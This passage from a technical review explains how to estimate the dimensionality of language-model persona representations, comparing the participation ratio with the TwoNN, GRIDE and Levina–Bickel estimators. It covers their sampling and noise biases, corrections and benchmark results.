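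Moving the whole cloud, rotating it or enlarging it uniformly leaves the PR unchanged. We can therefore use the PR to compare models whose activations differ in scale, but it gives no information about the cloud's position, orientation or overall size.

The PR doesn't depend on position, so, like centred cosines, it misses any shift that all the personas share. Costa and Vicente use this property to argue that a uniform shift towards a dark character can't explain a change in PR. The PR also doesn't depend on overall scale. If all the personas moved 90% of the way towards their average, it would stay the same, although the model would have nearly stopped distinguishing them. Studies that use the PR to look for a collapse of personas should therefore also report the total variance.

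The PR doesn't depend on which directions the points vary in. A cloud that varies mainly between cruel and kind characters can have the same PR as one that varies mainly between formal and casual ones. It also doesn't depend on how the points are arranged, beyond their variances, so a ring, a filled disc and four points at the corners of a square all have a PR of 2.

### Variance-threshold counts and effective rank

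The main alternative is the variance-threshold count. Another is the effective rank, which uses the entropy of the variance shares:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Like the PR, it equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. These measures can differ widely for the same cloud. The table compares them on two invented clouds. In the first, one component has 50% of the variance and 100 others have 0.5% each. In the second, ten components have 9.5% each, and noise spreads the remaining 5% evenly over 4,000 directions.

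| Measure | One dominant direction | Ten directions plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| PR | 3.96 | 11.1 |
| Effective rank | 20 | 16.5 |
| Components for 70% | 41 | 8 |
| Components for 99% | 99 | 3,210 |
| Rank | 101 | 4,010 |

For the second cloud, most people would want an answer of about ten. The PR and the 70% count come close, and the effective rank is somewhat too high. The 99% count mostly measures the noise, because reaching 99% takes 3,200 noise directions that together add 4% of the variance to that of the first ten components.

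The first cloud has no single correct dimension. Its PR is about 4 because the dominant direction accounts for almost all of the sum of squared eigenvalues, but the top four components hold only 51.5% of the variance. Reconstructing the personas would take far more than four coordinates.

The rank, effective rank and PR are members of the family $\left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$, with $q = 0$, $q \to 1$ and $q = 2$ respectively. Larger values of $q$ give less weight to small shares, so the PR never exceeds the effective rank, and a large gap between them indicates a long tail of weak directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* also notes that the effective rank is more sensitive to the tail than the PR.

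A published count of the components needed to reach a variance threshold only loosely constrains the PR. If $k$ components hold a share $s$ of the variance, the PR is at most $k/s^2$. Lu and colleagues' highest count, 19 components for 70%, is compatible with any PR from about 2 to about 39. The PR is near 2 if one component holds nearly 70% of the variance, and near 39 if the 19 components are equal. The first component's share, $p_1$, is often more informative because the PR must lie between $1/p_1$ and $1/p_1^2$.

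Chun and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from Gao and colleagues that if the PR is k, the top k principal components typically explain 70–80% of the variance. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* found 60–80% in language models. The paper treats this as too little to describe the space that contains the data, so it reports the PR without interpreting it and relies on the number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance. That number was on the order of 1,000 and grew in proportion to the ambient dimension. It would grow this way if the tail consisted of weak variation in every available direction, as in the second invented cloud, although real tails may also contain detail that the model uses.

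### Conventions that change the number

Software often returns the singular values of the centred data matrix, whose squares are proportional to the eigenvalues. For singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the correct PR uses 9, 1 and 1 and equals 121/83, or 1.46. Using 3, 1 and 1 instead gives 25/11, or 2.27. This mistake never lowers the PR, and in the invented cloud with one dominant direction it raises it from 3.96 to 60.5.

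Using unsquared singular values in the PR is sometimes appropriate. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, use them to describe a matrix of regression coefficients. The result is a reasonable summary of that matrix, but it is on a different scale from a PR based on covariance eigenvalues.

Some researchers use correlations in place of covariances. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares the survey answers of 12,442 people with answers that two language models gave on their behalf. It standardises each of the 15 survey outcomes before computing the PR, so that differences in scale and total variance between people and models can't affect the result. This makes sense for survey questions because each one is meaningful on its own. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are not meaningful in this way, and standardising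 them makes the PR depend on the choice of axes. It also gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot. Standardising raises the toy cast's PR from 1.47 to 2, because its two varying coordinates then have equal variance.

A third choice is which variation to measure. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* computes separate PRs for the variation within groups, between group averages, and in the pooled data. The first two don't add up to the third, because the PR is not a linear function of the covariance.

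### Too few personas lower it, noise raises it

Suppose a cloud consists of $n$ points of pure noise, with every one of $D$ coordinates independent and of variance 1. The true PR is $D$, but the points can't show it. Each diagonal entry $G_{ii}$ is a sum of $D$ squares, so it is close to $D$. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $D$ products that are positive or negative at random, so its square averages $D$. With $n$ diagonal entries and about $n^2$ others,

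$$\text{PR} \approx \frac{(nD)^2}{nD^2 + n^2 D} = \frac{nD}{n + D}$$

For 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 800. For 275 points it is about 258.

The same argument works for any cloud with a true PR of $\gamma$, provided that $\gamma$ is large and the deviations have similar lengths:

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Chun and colleagues derive a version with one more term, $1/Q$, where $Q$ is the number of recorded neurons. Neuroscientists need this term because they record a small sample of the neurons in a brain area. It drops out for language models because all their coordinates are available.

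| True PR | Measured with 21 personas | With 275 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 73.3 | 90.9 |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 216 | 500 |

With a few hundred personas, a measured PR of 5 or 10 is probably not an artefact of the sample size, but we can infer almost nothing about the true value from a measured PR close to the number of personas. The bias also shrinks the measured differences between models. If one model has a true PR of 200 and another has 100, measuring them with 275 roles would give about 116 and 73.

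The problem is worse when some roles deviate from the average much more than others. Chun and colleagues show that $n$ should then be multiplied by a factor that measures how evenly the total squared length is spread across the points. If a tenth of the roles are extreme characters and the rest are close to the average, the effective $n$ for 275 roles is about 27.

Noise in the role vectors has the opposite effect, raising the PR towards the ambient dimension. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes both biases for vectors that average a token's activations over many contexts, and assumes that the estimation error in each average is about equally large in every direction. Ten directions with variance 1 have a PR of 10, but adding noise with a variance of only 0.001 in each of 4,096 dimensions raises it to 19.8.

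The paper also warns that noise levels differ between models. In its setting, better models have more noise because their token representations vary more with context. Noise could similarly distort persona comparisons. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers within each role more erratic, its role vectors become noisier, and its PR could rise without any new differences between the roles. Noise concentrated in a few directions could lower the PR instead.

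### Correcting the estimate

The simplest correction is to solve the equation above for the true value, which gives $\gamma \approx n\,\text{PR}/(n - \text{PR})$. A measured PR of 10 from 275 roles becomes 10.4, and a measured PR of 150 becomes 330. The correction assumes similar lengths and becomes unstable as the PR approaches $n$.

In neuroscience, *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) found that its estimates of dimensionality depended on the number and duration of trials, and worked out the effect of the number of trials for normally distributed data. Chun and colleagues report that others plot the estimate against the sample size and check by eye whether it levels off, or extrapolate the curve if it doesn't. They criticise two earlier attempts at a formula, by Dahmen and colleagues and by Pospisil and Pillow, for strong assumptions about how the data are distributed.

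Their own estimator removes the source of the bias. The denominator of the PR should measure how much two independently drawn personas overlap, but the usual sum also pairs each persona with itself, and those terms are very large. For a cloud whose true mean is known to be zero, leaving them out gives

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} G_{ii}\,G_{jj}}{\sum_{i \neq j} G_{ij}^2}$$

For pure noise this comes to about $D^2/D = D$, which is the correct value. In practice the mean has to be estimated from the same data, so each persona's deviation depends on all the other personas. The full estimator therefore has further terms that combine three or four different personas. The numerator and denominator are then unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias, which the paper shows is usually negligible. The effective rank would be harder to correct in this way, because a logarithm can't be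 written as a finite sum of such products.

Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data with a true dimension of 50 and recovered that value over a wide range of sample sizes. By their formula, the usual estimate from 200 stimuli and 100 neurons would be about 29. They also tested the estimator on four sets of brain recordings, where the true dimension is unknown, and found that its estimates changed less than those of the other estimators as they discarded data.

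Their language-model test used Llama 3's last-token activations, which have 4,096 coordinates, for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much too low but still followed roughly the right pattern, rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers. Correcting for the number of coordinates made almost no difference, as expected when all of them are available.

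To remove noise, Chun and colleagues use two recordings of the same stimuli and take each inner product between a vector from one recording and a vector from the other. For personas, one could split each role's responses into two halves and compute a role vector from each. *Through the Looking Glass* does something similar with two disjoint sets of contexts. Chun and colleagues' method squares the inner product between role $i$ from the first half and role $j$ from the second, so noise that is correlated across coordinates doesn't cancel, and noise from sampling responses is probably correlated in this way. Multiplying that inner product by the one between role $i$ from the second half and role $j$ from the first avoids the problem, because the noise in the two factors is independent.

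Corrections for sample size also assume that the personas are random draws from a larger population. A list of roles written by a researcher or a language model is not a random sample, and it may contain near-duplicates such as *pirate* and *buccaneer*. Chun and colleagues' method can reweight the points if the sample differs from the intended population in a known way, but nobody has defined the population of all personas, so it is unclear what a corrected PR of 330 from 275 roles would estimate. If the question is only about the 275 roles on the list, there is no sampling bias to correct, and the ordinary PR needs adjusting only for noise.

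## Theory of the TwoNN estimator

TwoNN estimates dimension using only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, because a curved surface is almost flat over short enough distances. For points spread round a circle, TwoNN is meant to give 1, whereas the participation ratio gives 2.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, with data such as molecular simulations in mind. A simulated molecule can in principle vary in three directions per atom, but neighbouring atoms restrict each other and most of those movements are tiny. Facco and colleagues wanted to count the few "soft" directions in which the molecule can move significantly.

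### From two distances to a dimension

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let $\mu = r_2/r_1$, which is at least 1. Suppose that the points lie at random, with constant density, throughout the ball that reaches out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside that ball. For $\mu$ to exceed some value $x$, the nearest neighbour must fall within a smaller ball of radius $r_2/x$. In $d$ dimensions the volume of a ball grows as the $d$th power of its radius, so the smaller ball has a share $x^{-d}$ of the volume. The distribution function of $\mu$ is therefore

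$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$$

Facco and colleagues show that the volume of the ball from a point out to its nearest neighbour and the volume of the shell between its first and second nearest neighbours are independent and have the same exponential distribution, whose rate is the density. Dividing one volume by the other cancels the density. Crowded and sparse parts of a point cloud can therefore contribute to the same estimate, as long as the density changes little within each small neighbourhood.

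High-dimensional clouds have ratios close to 1 because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, so the nearest neighbour is usually there too. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten.

### Two ways to read off the dimension

The formula for $F$ implies that $\ln\mu$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points is one over the average logarithm:

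$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

Suppose that five points have ratios of 1.10, 1.25, 1.40, 1.60 and 2.00. Their logarithms add up to 1.818, so $\hat d = 5/1.818 = 2.75$. This estimator is too high on average. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) gives the unbiased form, which has $N-1$ in the numerator. For these five points, the unbiased estimate is $4/1.818 = 2.20$.

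Facco and colleagues fit a straight line instead. Rearranging the distribution function gives

$$-\ln\bigl(1 - F(\mu)\bigr) = d\,\ln\mu$$

TwoNN sorts the ratios, sets $F = i/N$ for the $i$th smallest, plots $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$ and fits a line through the origin. The slope of this line is the estimated dimension. The largest ratio must be left out because it has $F = 1$, which makes $-\ln(1-F)$ infinite. The other four points in the example give a slope of 3.05.

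Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10% of the ratios because a few isolated points with very large ratios can tilt the fitted line. In one heavy-tailed test cloud with a true dimension of 20, trimming changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. Trimming is safe only if each remaining ratio keeps its original rank. Dropping the largest 10% and putting the rest into the maximum-likelihood formula gives an estimate about 34% too high, even when every assumption holds, because the largest logarithms are missing.

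If the plotted points bend away from a straight line, the ratios do not follow the assumed distribution, and no single slope describes the points.

### Precision

The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the average of $N$ independent logarithms has a relative standard error of $1/\sqrt N$, which is 6% for 275 points and 35% for 8. Denti and colleagues give the exact variance of the unbiased estimate as $d^2/(N-2)$. This barely changes the error for 275 points but raises it to 41% for 8. For the five ratios above, the 95% confidence interval for $d$ runs from 0.9 to 5.6.

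With 275 personas and an estimate of 10, the interval is roughly 8.8 to 11.2. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* used 5,000 prompts per dataset to keep its TwoNN estimates stable, which gives a standard error of about 1.4%. Sampling error is therefore tolerable at the usual size of a persona study, but violations of the estimator's assumptions can cause much larger errors.

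### Independent points

The derivation assumes that the points are drawn at random, but a written list of roles is not a random sample. A writer who tries not to repeat roles will space them more evenly than chance would, which moves the ratios towards 1 and raises the estimate. On a perfect square grid, the two nearest neighbours of every point are equally far away, so every logarithm is 0 and the estimate is infinite, even though the grid is two-dimensional. A list full of synonyms raises the ratios and lowers the estimate.

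The ratios are not quite independent even when the points are. Two points are often each other's nearest neighbour, and then they have the same $r_1$. On a plane, this is true of about 62% of randomly placed points. Denti and colleagues found a small, consistent bias in TwoNN on simulated data that otherwise met its assumptions, and they think this correlation is the most likely cause. The correlation probably also makes the standard error above slightly too small.

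### Constant density out to the second neighbour

TwoNN assumes that the density of points is roughly constant out to each point's second neighbour. This is a weak assumption when there are many points in few dimensions, because the second neighbour is then very close, but a strong one for a few hundred points in ten dimensions. If $N$ points fill a $d$-dimensional ball evenly, the typical distance to the second neighbour is about $(2/N)^{1/d}$ times the radius of the ball, ignoring edges.

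| True dimension | Distance to second neighbour, 275 points (share of radius) | Points needed to bring it down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 200 |
| 5 | 37% | 200,000 |
| 10 | 61% | 20 billion |
| 20 | 78% | $2 \times 10^{20}$ |

So in ten dimensions the "local" neighbourhood of a typical persona covers much of the cloud. The density is unlikely to be constant across it, and many neighbourhoods will extend past the edge of the cloud. The surface may also curve appreciably within them, which would remove the main reason for preferring TwoNN to a linear measure.

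Valeriani and colleagues checked this assumption for their protein representations by finding, for each point, how many neighbours the density stays constant over. The average was six, more than the two that TwoNN needs. However, their main dataset had about 25,000 proteins, and a test on 275 personas would probably have too little data to detect a change in density.

### No duplicates

If two points coincide, $r_1$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Near-duplicates are more dangerous because the software still returns a number, but their very large ratios pull the estimate down.

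Lu and colleagues' procedure can produce near-duplicate vectors, since one role may yield both a "fully" and a "somewhat" in-role vector. If every role yielded at least one vector, their counts imply that 54% to 81% of the vectors have such a sibling, depending on the model. Suppose a cloud has a true dimension of 10, and half its points have a sibling three times closer than their next neighbour. The logarithm of the distance ratio is $\ln 3 = 1.10$ for those points and averages 0.10 for the others, so the mean is 0.60 and the estimate is 1.7. Discarding the largest 10% of the ratios would remove only a fifth of the points with siblings.

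The two versions of a role may not be that close. In the "somewhat" responses the model still identifies as an AI, which could shift all of those vectors a long way in the same direction. The vectors would then form two parallel copies of one cloud, and most points would have both nearest neighbours in their own copy, so including both versions of each role would distort the estimate little. Repeating the estimate with one vector per role would be an easy check.

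The participation ratio does not have this weakness, because copying every point in a cloud leaves its covariance, and therefore its PR, unchanged. Researchers who find a much lower TwoNN than PR should rule out near-duplicates before concluding that the cloud is curved.

### No noise at the scale of neighbour distances

If the random error in the role vectors spreads evenly over thousands of directions, it adds nearly the same amount, $s^2$, to every squared distance between two role vectors. The distances become more alike, the ratios move towards 1 and the estimate rises. If neighbours would be a distance $r$ apart without noise, and $s$ is not much larger than $r$, the result is roughly

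$$\hat d \approx d\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{r^2}\right)$$

TwoNN would therefore estimate a dimension of about 20 for a cloud with a true dimension of 10 if noise alone separated two role vectors by as much as the real differences between neighbours do.

The noise also varies from role to role. The error of a vector based on 10 responses is about 11 times as long as that of a vector based on 1,200. Split-half role vectors, which can correct the PR for noise, can also be used to estimate $s$ for the full averages, by dividing the distance between a role's two half-vectors by $\sqrt 2$. If $s$ is close to the distance between neighbouring roles, TwoNN is mostly measuring the noise.

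TwoNN also assumes that the whole cloud has one dimension. If half the personas lie on a surface of dimension 2 and half on one of dimension 10, the mean logarithm is 0.3 and TwoNN gives 3.3, well below the midpoint of 6. Denti and colleagues point to an extension called Hidalgo, which sorts the points into groups with different dimensions. The R package *intRinsic* (2021) includes both Hidalgo and TwoNN.

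### Changing the scale

The dimension of a noisy surface depends on the scale at which it is measured. A sheet of paper, for example, is two-dimensional at the scale of a desk and three-dimensional at the scale of its fibres. TwoNN estimates the dimension at the scale of the distances between neighbouring points. Collecting more points shortens these distances, so the estimate may rise as they approach the scale of the noise.

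Facco and colleagues test how their estimates change with the distance between neighbours. They divide the data at random into subsets, apply TwoNN to each and average the results, then repeat with smaller subsets, in which neighbours are further apart. A plateau, where the estimate barely changes with subset size, suggests that noise is not driving it. For 50,000 points on a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, they found a plateau at 2 for subsets of around 1,000 points. With very few points the estimate falls towards 1, since two points always lie on a line. Valeriani and colleagues found that the estimate depended least on scale between a half and an eighth of their data, so they reported the estimate for a quarter.

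Small subsets give erratic estimates. Denti and colleagues therefore keep all the points and look at more distant neighbours. Their estimator, GRIDE, uses the ratio of the distances to neighbours number $n_1$ and $n_2$, usually with $n_2 = 2n_1$. Under constant density this ratio has the probability density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{n_2 - n_1 - 1}}{\mu^{(n_2-1)d+1}\,B(n_2 - n_1,\, n_1)}$$

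where $B$ is the Beta function. For $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$ it reduces to $d\mu^{-d-1}$, which is TwoNN. Otherwise a computer usually has to find the most likely $d$ numerically. The intuition is simple, though. A ball that contains twice as many points has about twice the volume, so its radius is larger by a factor of $2^{1/d}$.

More distant neighbours also make each ratio more informative. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) illustrates that the ratio's distributions for different dimensions overlap less as $n_1$ grows. By the same theory, one ratio between the 16th and 32nd neighbours determines $d$ to within about 26%, compared with 100% for one TwoNN ratio. The gain over a whole dataset is smaller because large neighbourhoods share points.

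Denti and colleagues compared the two tests on 5,000 points from a noisy spiral with a true dimension of 1:

| Method | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all points | 2.99 | 2.91–3.08 |
| TwoNN, 5 points | 1.71 | 0.69–4.37 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 250 and 500 | 1.56 | 1.557–1.562 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 750 and 1,500 | 0.997 | 0.996–0.998 |

The narrow interval around 1.56 excludes the true value because it accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of scale. The last row also makes GRIDE look somewhat better than it is. In the same paper, estimates for cubes of up to ten dimensions fall towards 1 as the neighbourhoods grow to include most of the data, so a true dimension of 1 is the easiest to recover by enlarging the neighbourhoods.

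GRIDE needs the density to be constant out to neighbour $n_2$, which is a stronger assumption than TwoNN makes. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes it the other way round, as a relaxation of TwoNN's assumption, but sensibly chooses $n_1$ from a range where the estimate is stable. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception in the Human Brain?* (2026) also calls for using several neighbourhood sizes. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) lets the size vary from point to point, to balance robustness to noise against the need for constant density.

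Neither test is very informative for a small, high-dimensional persona cloud. In ten dimensions, keeping a quarter of the points increases the distances between neighbours by only 15%, and the 32nd neighbour is only about 1.3 times as far away as the second. An estimate that stays constant over such a narrow range of distances could still be mostly noise, so the split-half comparison is a better safeguard.

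### The Levina–Bickel estimator

An older estimator uses all of the $k$ nearest neighbours. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, compute a dimension at each point $x$,

$$\hat m_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

where $r_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$th neighbour. They average this over all the points, and then over every $k$ from 10 to 20. The larger neighbourhoods reduce the influence of noise and of chance, but the density has to stay constant over a wider region.

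Denti and colleagues report a correction by MacKay and Ghahramani, who argued for averaging the inverses of the local estimates and then inverting the result. With $k = 2$ the corrected version is exactly $N/\sum \ln\mu_i$. The order of these steps matters a great deal when $k$ is small. In the five-point example, averaging the local values of $1/\ln\mu$ gives 4.30, while inverting the average logarithm gives 2.75. At $k = 10$ the uncorrected estimate is about 12% too high in theory, and Levina and Bickel note that dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ would remove this bias.

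They also report a bias in the other direction, which grows with the dimension. They say all dimension estimators share this bias, and attribute it partly to the very large samples that high dimensions require. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* used their estimator as a sanity check on TwoNN. Agreement between the two supports the choice of neighbourhood size, but both would be wrong if the points were not random draws or the density varied too quickly.

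### Which operations change the estimate

TwoNN depends only on ratios of distances, so shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling the whole cloud does not change the estimate when distances are Euclidean. Mean-centring is a shift, so in theory it has no effect on TwoNN, although it strongly affects cosines and the PR. Centring can still help numerically, because software that computes distances from inner products in 16-bit precision may lose the deviations from the shared mean entirely if they are a hundredth of its length.

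Scaling every vector to unit length changes the estimate because it discards one coordinate, the distance from the origin. Points that fill a disc centred on the origin end up on a circle, and their dimension drops from 2 to 1. As with cosines, this scaling removes most of the variation along the shared mean from raw role vectors, and each role's distance from the average from centred ones. Standardising coordinates or whitening the cloud can also change the estimate by changing which personas are nearest to each other.

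Cosine distance, defined as one minus the cosine, causes a more specific error. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of unit length,

$$1 - \cos(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|u - v\|^2$$

so cosine distance is half the square of the Euclidean distance. Squaring the distances squares every ratio and doubles every logarithm, which halves the estimate. If the ratios in the five-point example came from unit vectors, switching to cosine distance would turn 2.75 into 1.38. Denti and colleagues state their theorems for a generic distance, but the derivation needs the volume of a ball to grow as the $d$th power of its radius, and under cosine distance it grows as the power $d/2$. Taking the square root of the cosine distances before computing the ratios corrects the factor of two, though the effect of the unit-length scaling remains.

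## Tests on data of known dimension, and why the two estimators disagree

Persona clouds never satisfy TwoNN's assumptions exactly, so the size of the resulting error matters in practice. Researchers measure it by running TwoNN on generated points whose true dimension they know.

### Clouds with and without edges

Facco and colleagues tested TwoNN on clouds of 2,500 points. They got 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a Swiss roll, which is a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. They also generated clouds in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, ranging in size from 20 points to 25,000. The estimates approached the true dimension as the number of points grew, and did so faster in low dimensions.

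The estimate of 14.09 is more accurate than TwoNN would give for an ordinary cube, because this cube had no edges. Facco and colleagues joined each face to the opposite one, as in a video game where a character who walks off the right of the screen reappears on the left. With real edges, 77% of the points in a 14-dimensional cube lie within 5% of the cube's width from some face. A ball around such a point extends outside the cube, where there are no points, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than in the interior. This raises the ratio of the two neighbour distances and lowers the estimate. Facco and colleagues write that TwoNN overestimates the dimension of ordinary cubes, which is probably a slip, because the geometry implies an underestimate.

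Persona clouds are more likely to thin out gradually than to stop at a sharp edge, so a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud is a better model for them. Let $P(r)$ be the probability that another point lies within distance $r$ of a given point. The local growth exponent is

$$\delta(r) = \frac{d \ln P(r)}{d \ln r}$$

and it equals the true dimension if the density is constant. For points drawn independently, the average log ratio is

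$$\mathbb{E}[\ln \mu] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\delta(r_1)}\right]$$

where $r_1$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The exponent is too low near the centre of a Gaussian cloud, where the density falls in every direction. It is too high on the outskirts, where a growing ball reaches into the crowded middle. The two errors nearly cancel in five dimensions, but in higher dimensions the estimate is too low. The table gives approximate expected estimates for round Gaussian clouds, with the participation ratio (PR) for comparison.

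| True dimension | TwoNN, 275 points | TwoNN, 1,000 points | TwoNN, 25,000 points | PR, 275 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| 50 | 29 | 31 | 36 | 42 |
| 100 | 44 | 48 | 56 | 73 |

With a few hundred personas, a TwoNN estimate of up to about 10 needs little correction for this bias. Above that, the shortfall grows quickly, and an estimate of 29 could mean a true dimension of 50. Adding more personas helps little. In 50 dimensions, going from 275 to 25,000 points raises the estimate only from 29 to 36. This fits a rule of thumb in *scikit-dimension* (Bac, Mirkes and colleagues, 2021) that estimates are likely to be unreliable when the dimension is much larger than the natural logarithm of the number of points, which is 5.6 for 275 points and 10.1 for 25,000.

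A sample of 275 points from a round, perfectly flat cloud in 50 dimensions gives a PR of 42 and a TwoNN estimate of 29, so a PR above the TwoNN estimate is not in itself evidence that a cloud is curved.

Published estimates for language models need the same caution. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) ran TwoNN on about 1,800 token vectors per layer in six small models, and the estimated dimension peaked at 19 to 22 in every model. TwoNN would give the same values for that many points from a round Gaussian whose true dimension was between about 23 and 28.

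### What larger benchmarks add

Bac and colleagues' scikit-dimension package includes a standard collection of test datasets of known dimension. *A Novel Approach for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2025) ran many estimators on 24 of them and concluded that the accuracy of its own method depends on the shape of the data. One difficult case was a curve recorded in 13 coordinates, only three of which were nonzero.

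The accuracy of other estimators also depends on the shape of the data. DANCo, which uses the angles between neighbours as well as their distances, ranked first in a 2015 benchmark by Campadelli and colleagues, according to *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025). Facco and colleagues found it somewhat more accurate than TwoNN on clouds with sharp boundaries, but on a heavy-tailed cloud of dimension 20 it gave about 13, while TwoNN gave about 22.

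Bac and colleagues also ran 19 estimators on 521 real datasets. They did not know the true dimensions, so the comparison measured agreement rather than accuracy. The estimators agreed to some extent on which datasets had more dimensions, and this shared ranking accounted for 42.6% of the variation in their scores. A further 21.3% mostly reflected differences between measures based on principal components, such as the PR, and nonlinear ones.

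TwoNN gave results similar to the Levina–Bickel estimator's, while DANCo belonged to a different group, so DANCo is a more independent check on TwoNN than Levina–Bickel is. Bac and colleagues suggest averaging the standardised scores of all the estimators into a consensus. That may be useful for sorting hundreds of datasets, but for a single persona cloud it would hide the disagreement between linear and nonlinear measures, which contains information about the cloud's shape.

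### Curved, stretched and clustered clouds

The closed curve with the 20 coordinates $\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \ldots, \cos 10\theta, \sin 10\theta$ varies equally in 20 directions, so its true PR is 20. A sample of 275 random points on it gives a PR of about 18.6. TwoNN gives about 1, because each point's nearest neighbours lie just ahead of or behind it on the curve.

TwoNN gives about 1 for a curve only if neighbouring points are closer together than the size of the curve's tightest bend. If the coordinates continue up to $\cos 2048\theta$ and $\sin 2048\theta$, the fastest ones oscillate about seven times between one of the 275 points and the next. All the points are then almost equally far apart, and TwoNN gives far more than 1 although the points still lie on a single curve.

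A stretched cloud produces the opposite disagreement. Suppose a Gaussian cloud has variance 100 in one direction and variance 1 in each of nine others. Its PR is 1.2, because the long direction has 92% of the variance. With 275 points, TwoNN gives between 8 and 9, because it uses only the distances between close neighbours, and those neighbours can differ in all ten directions. The estimate would exclude the nine thin directions only if they were much thinner than the distance between neighbours.

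If the personas form clusters, either estimate can be larger, because the two can describe different features of the cloud. With 20 tight, well-separated groups, the PR mostly reflects how the group centres are arranged and will be at most about 19. TwoNN mostly measures the spread inside a group, since a persona's two nearest neighbours belong to its own group.

| Result | Shape it suggests | Other explanations |
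|---|---|---|
| PR well above TwoNN | Curved surface | Clusters, near-duplicates, or a round cloud with too few points for its dimension |
| PR well below TwoNN | Stretched cloud | Noise at the scale of neighbour distances, clusters, or a few outlier coordinates |
| PR close to TwoNN | Flat, round cloud of low dimension | Stretching and curvature that cancel out |

### Text with a known number of free choices

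*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* tested language models on artificial 17-word sentences, in which 12 of the words each came from a separate list of 50. Choosing these words independently gave 12 independent choices per sentence. Tying neighbouring words together in pairs, threes or fours, so that picking one fixed the others, reduced this to 6, 4 or 3. For each version, the paper recorded the residual stream at the last token for samples of 10,000 sentences.

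TwoNN ranked the four versions in the right order, but its estimates did not match the number of choices. The gap between the estimates for 12 choices and 3 choices settled at about 25 during training, so the estimate for 12 choices must have been above 25. One choice can add more than one dimension, because 50 animals or 50 jobs don't line up along a single coordinate. For personas, this suggests that TwoNN can compare clouds built in the same way, but an estimate of 10 does not mean that the model has ten traits.

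These are the sentences whose PR was below the TwoNN estimate, a result that is not interpreted in the paper. (Two figure captions describe the PR as higher, which contradicts the text and would not have needed explaining.) The simplest explanation is that the cloud of points is stretched, so that a few directions carry most of the variance, while sentences that are close together still differ in many smaller ways.

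The directions with the most variance may not be meaningful. In Pythia-160m, fewer than 50 principal components explained 99% of the variance for shuffled sentences at some layers. The paper traced this to a few outlier coordinates. Researchers should check whether a persona cloud's PR changes much after removing such coordinates.

Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered TwoNN but raised the number of components needed for 99% of the variance. Unlike TwoNN, that number also closely tracked how poorly gzip compressed the text, except in Pythia-160m. The paper concludes that linear dimension reflects surface form and TwoNN reflects meaning. The evidence is weaker for the claim about TwoNN, because shuffled text is also unlike anything the models saw in training, and that alone could change the geometry.

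### Speech recognisers

*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* measured two speech-recognition models whose activations have 512 coordinates. The table compares layer 15, where the variance was most spread out, with the final layer. CTC and RNN-T are the models' two methods of turning sound into text. Far-field speech is recorded at a distance from the microphone.

| Model and audio | PR, layer 15 | PR, final layer | TwoNN, layer 15 | TwoNN, final layer |
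|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, clean | 57 | 37 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| CTC, far-field | 32 | 15 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| RNN-T, clean | 97 | 51 | 9.1 | 11.0 |
| RNN-T, far-field | 37 | 15 | 10.3 | 11.3 |

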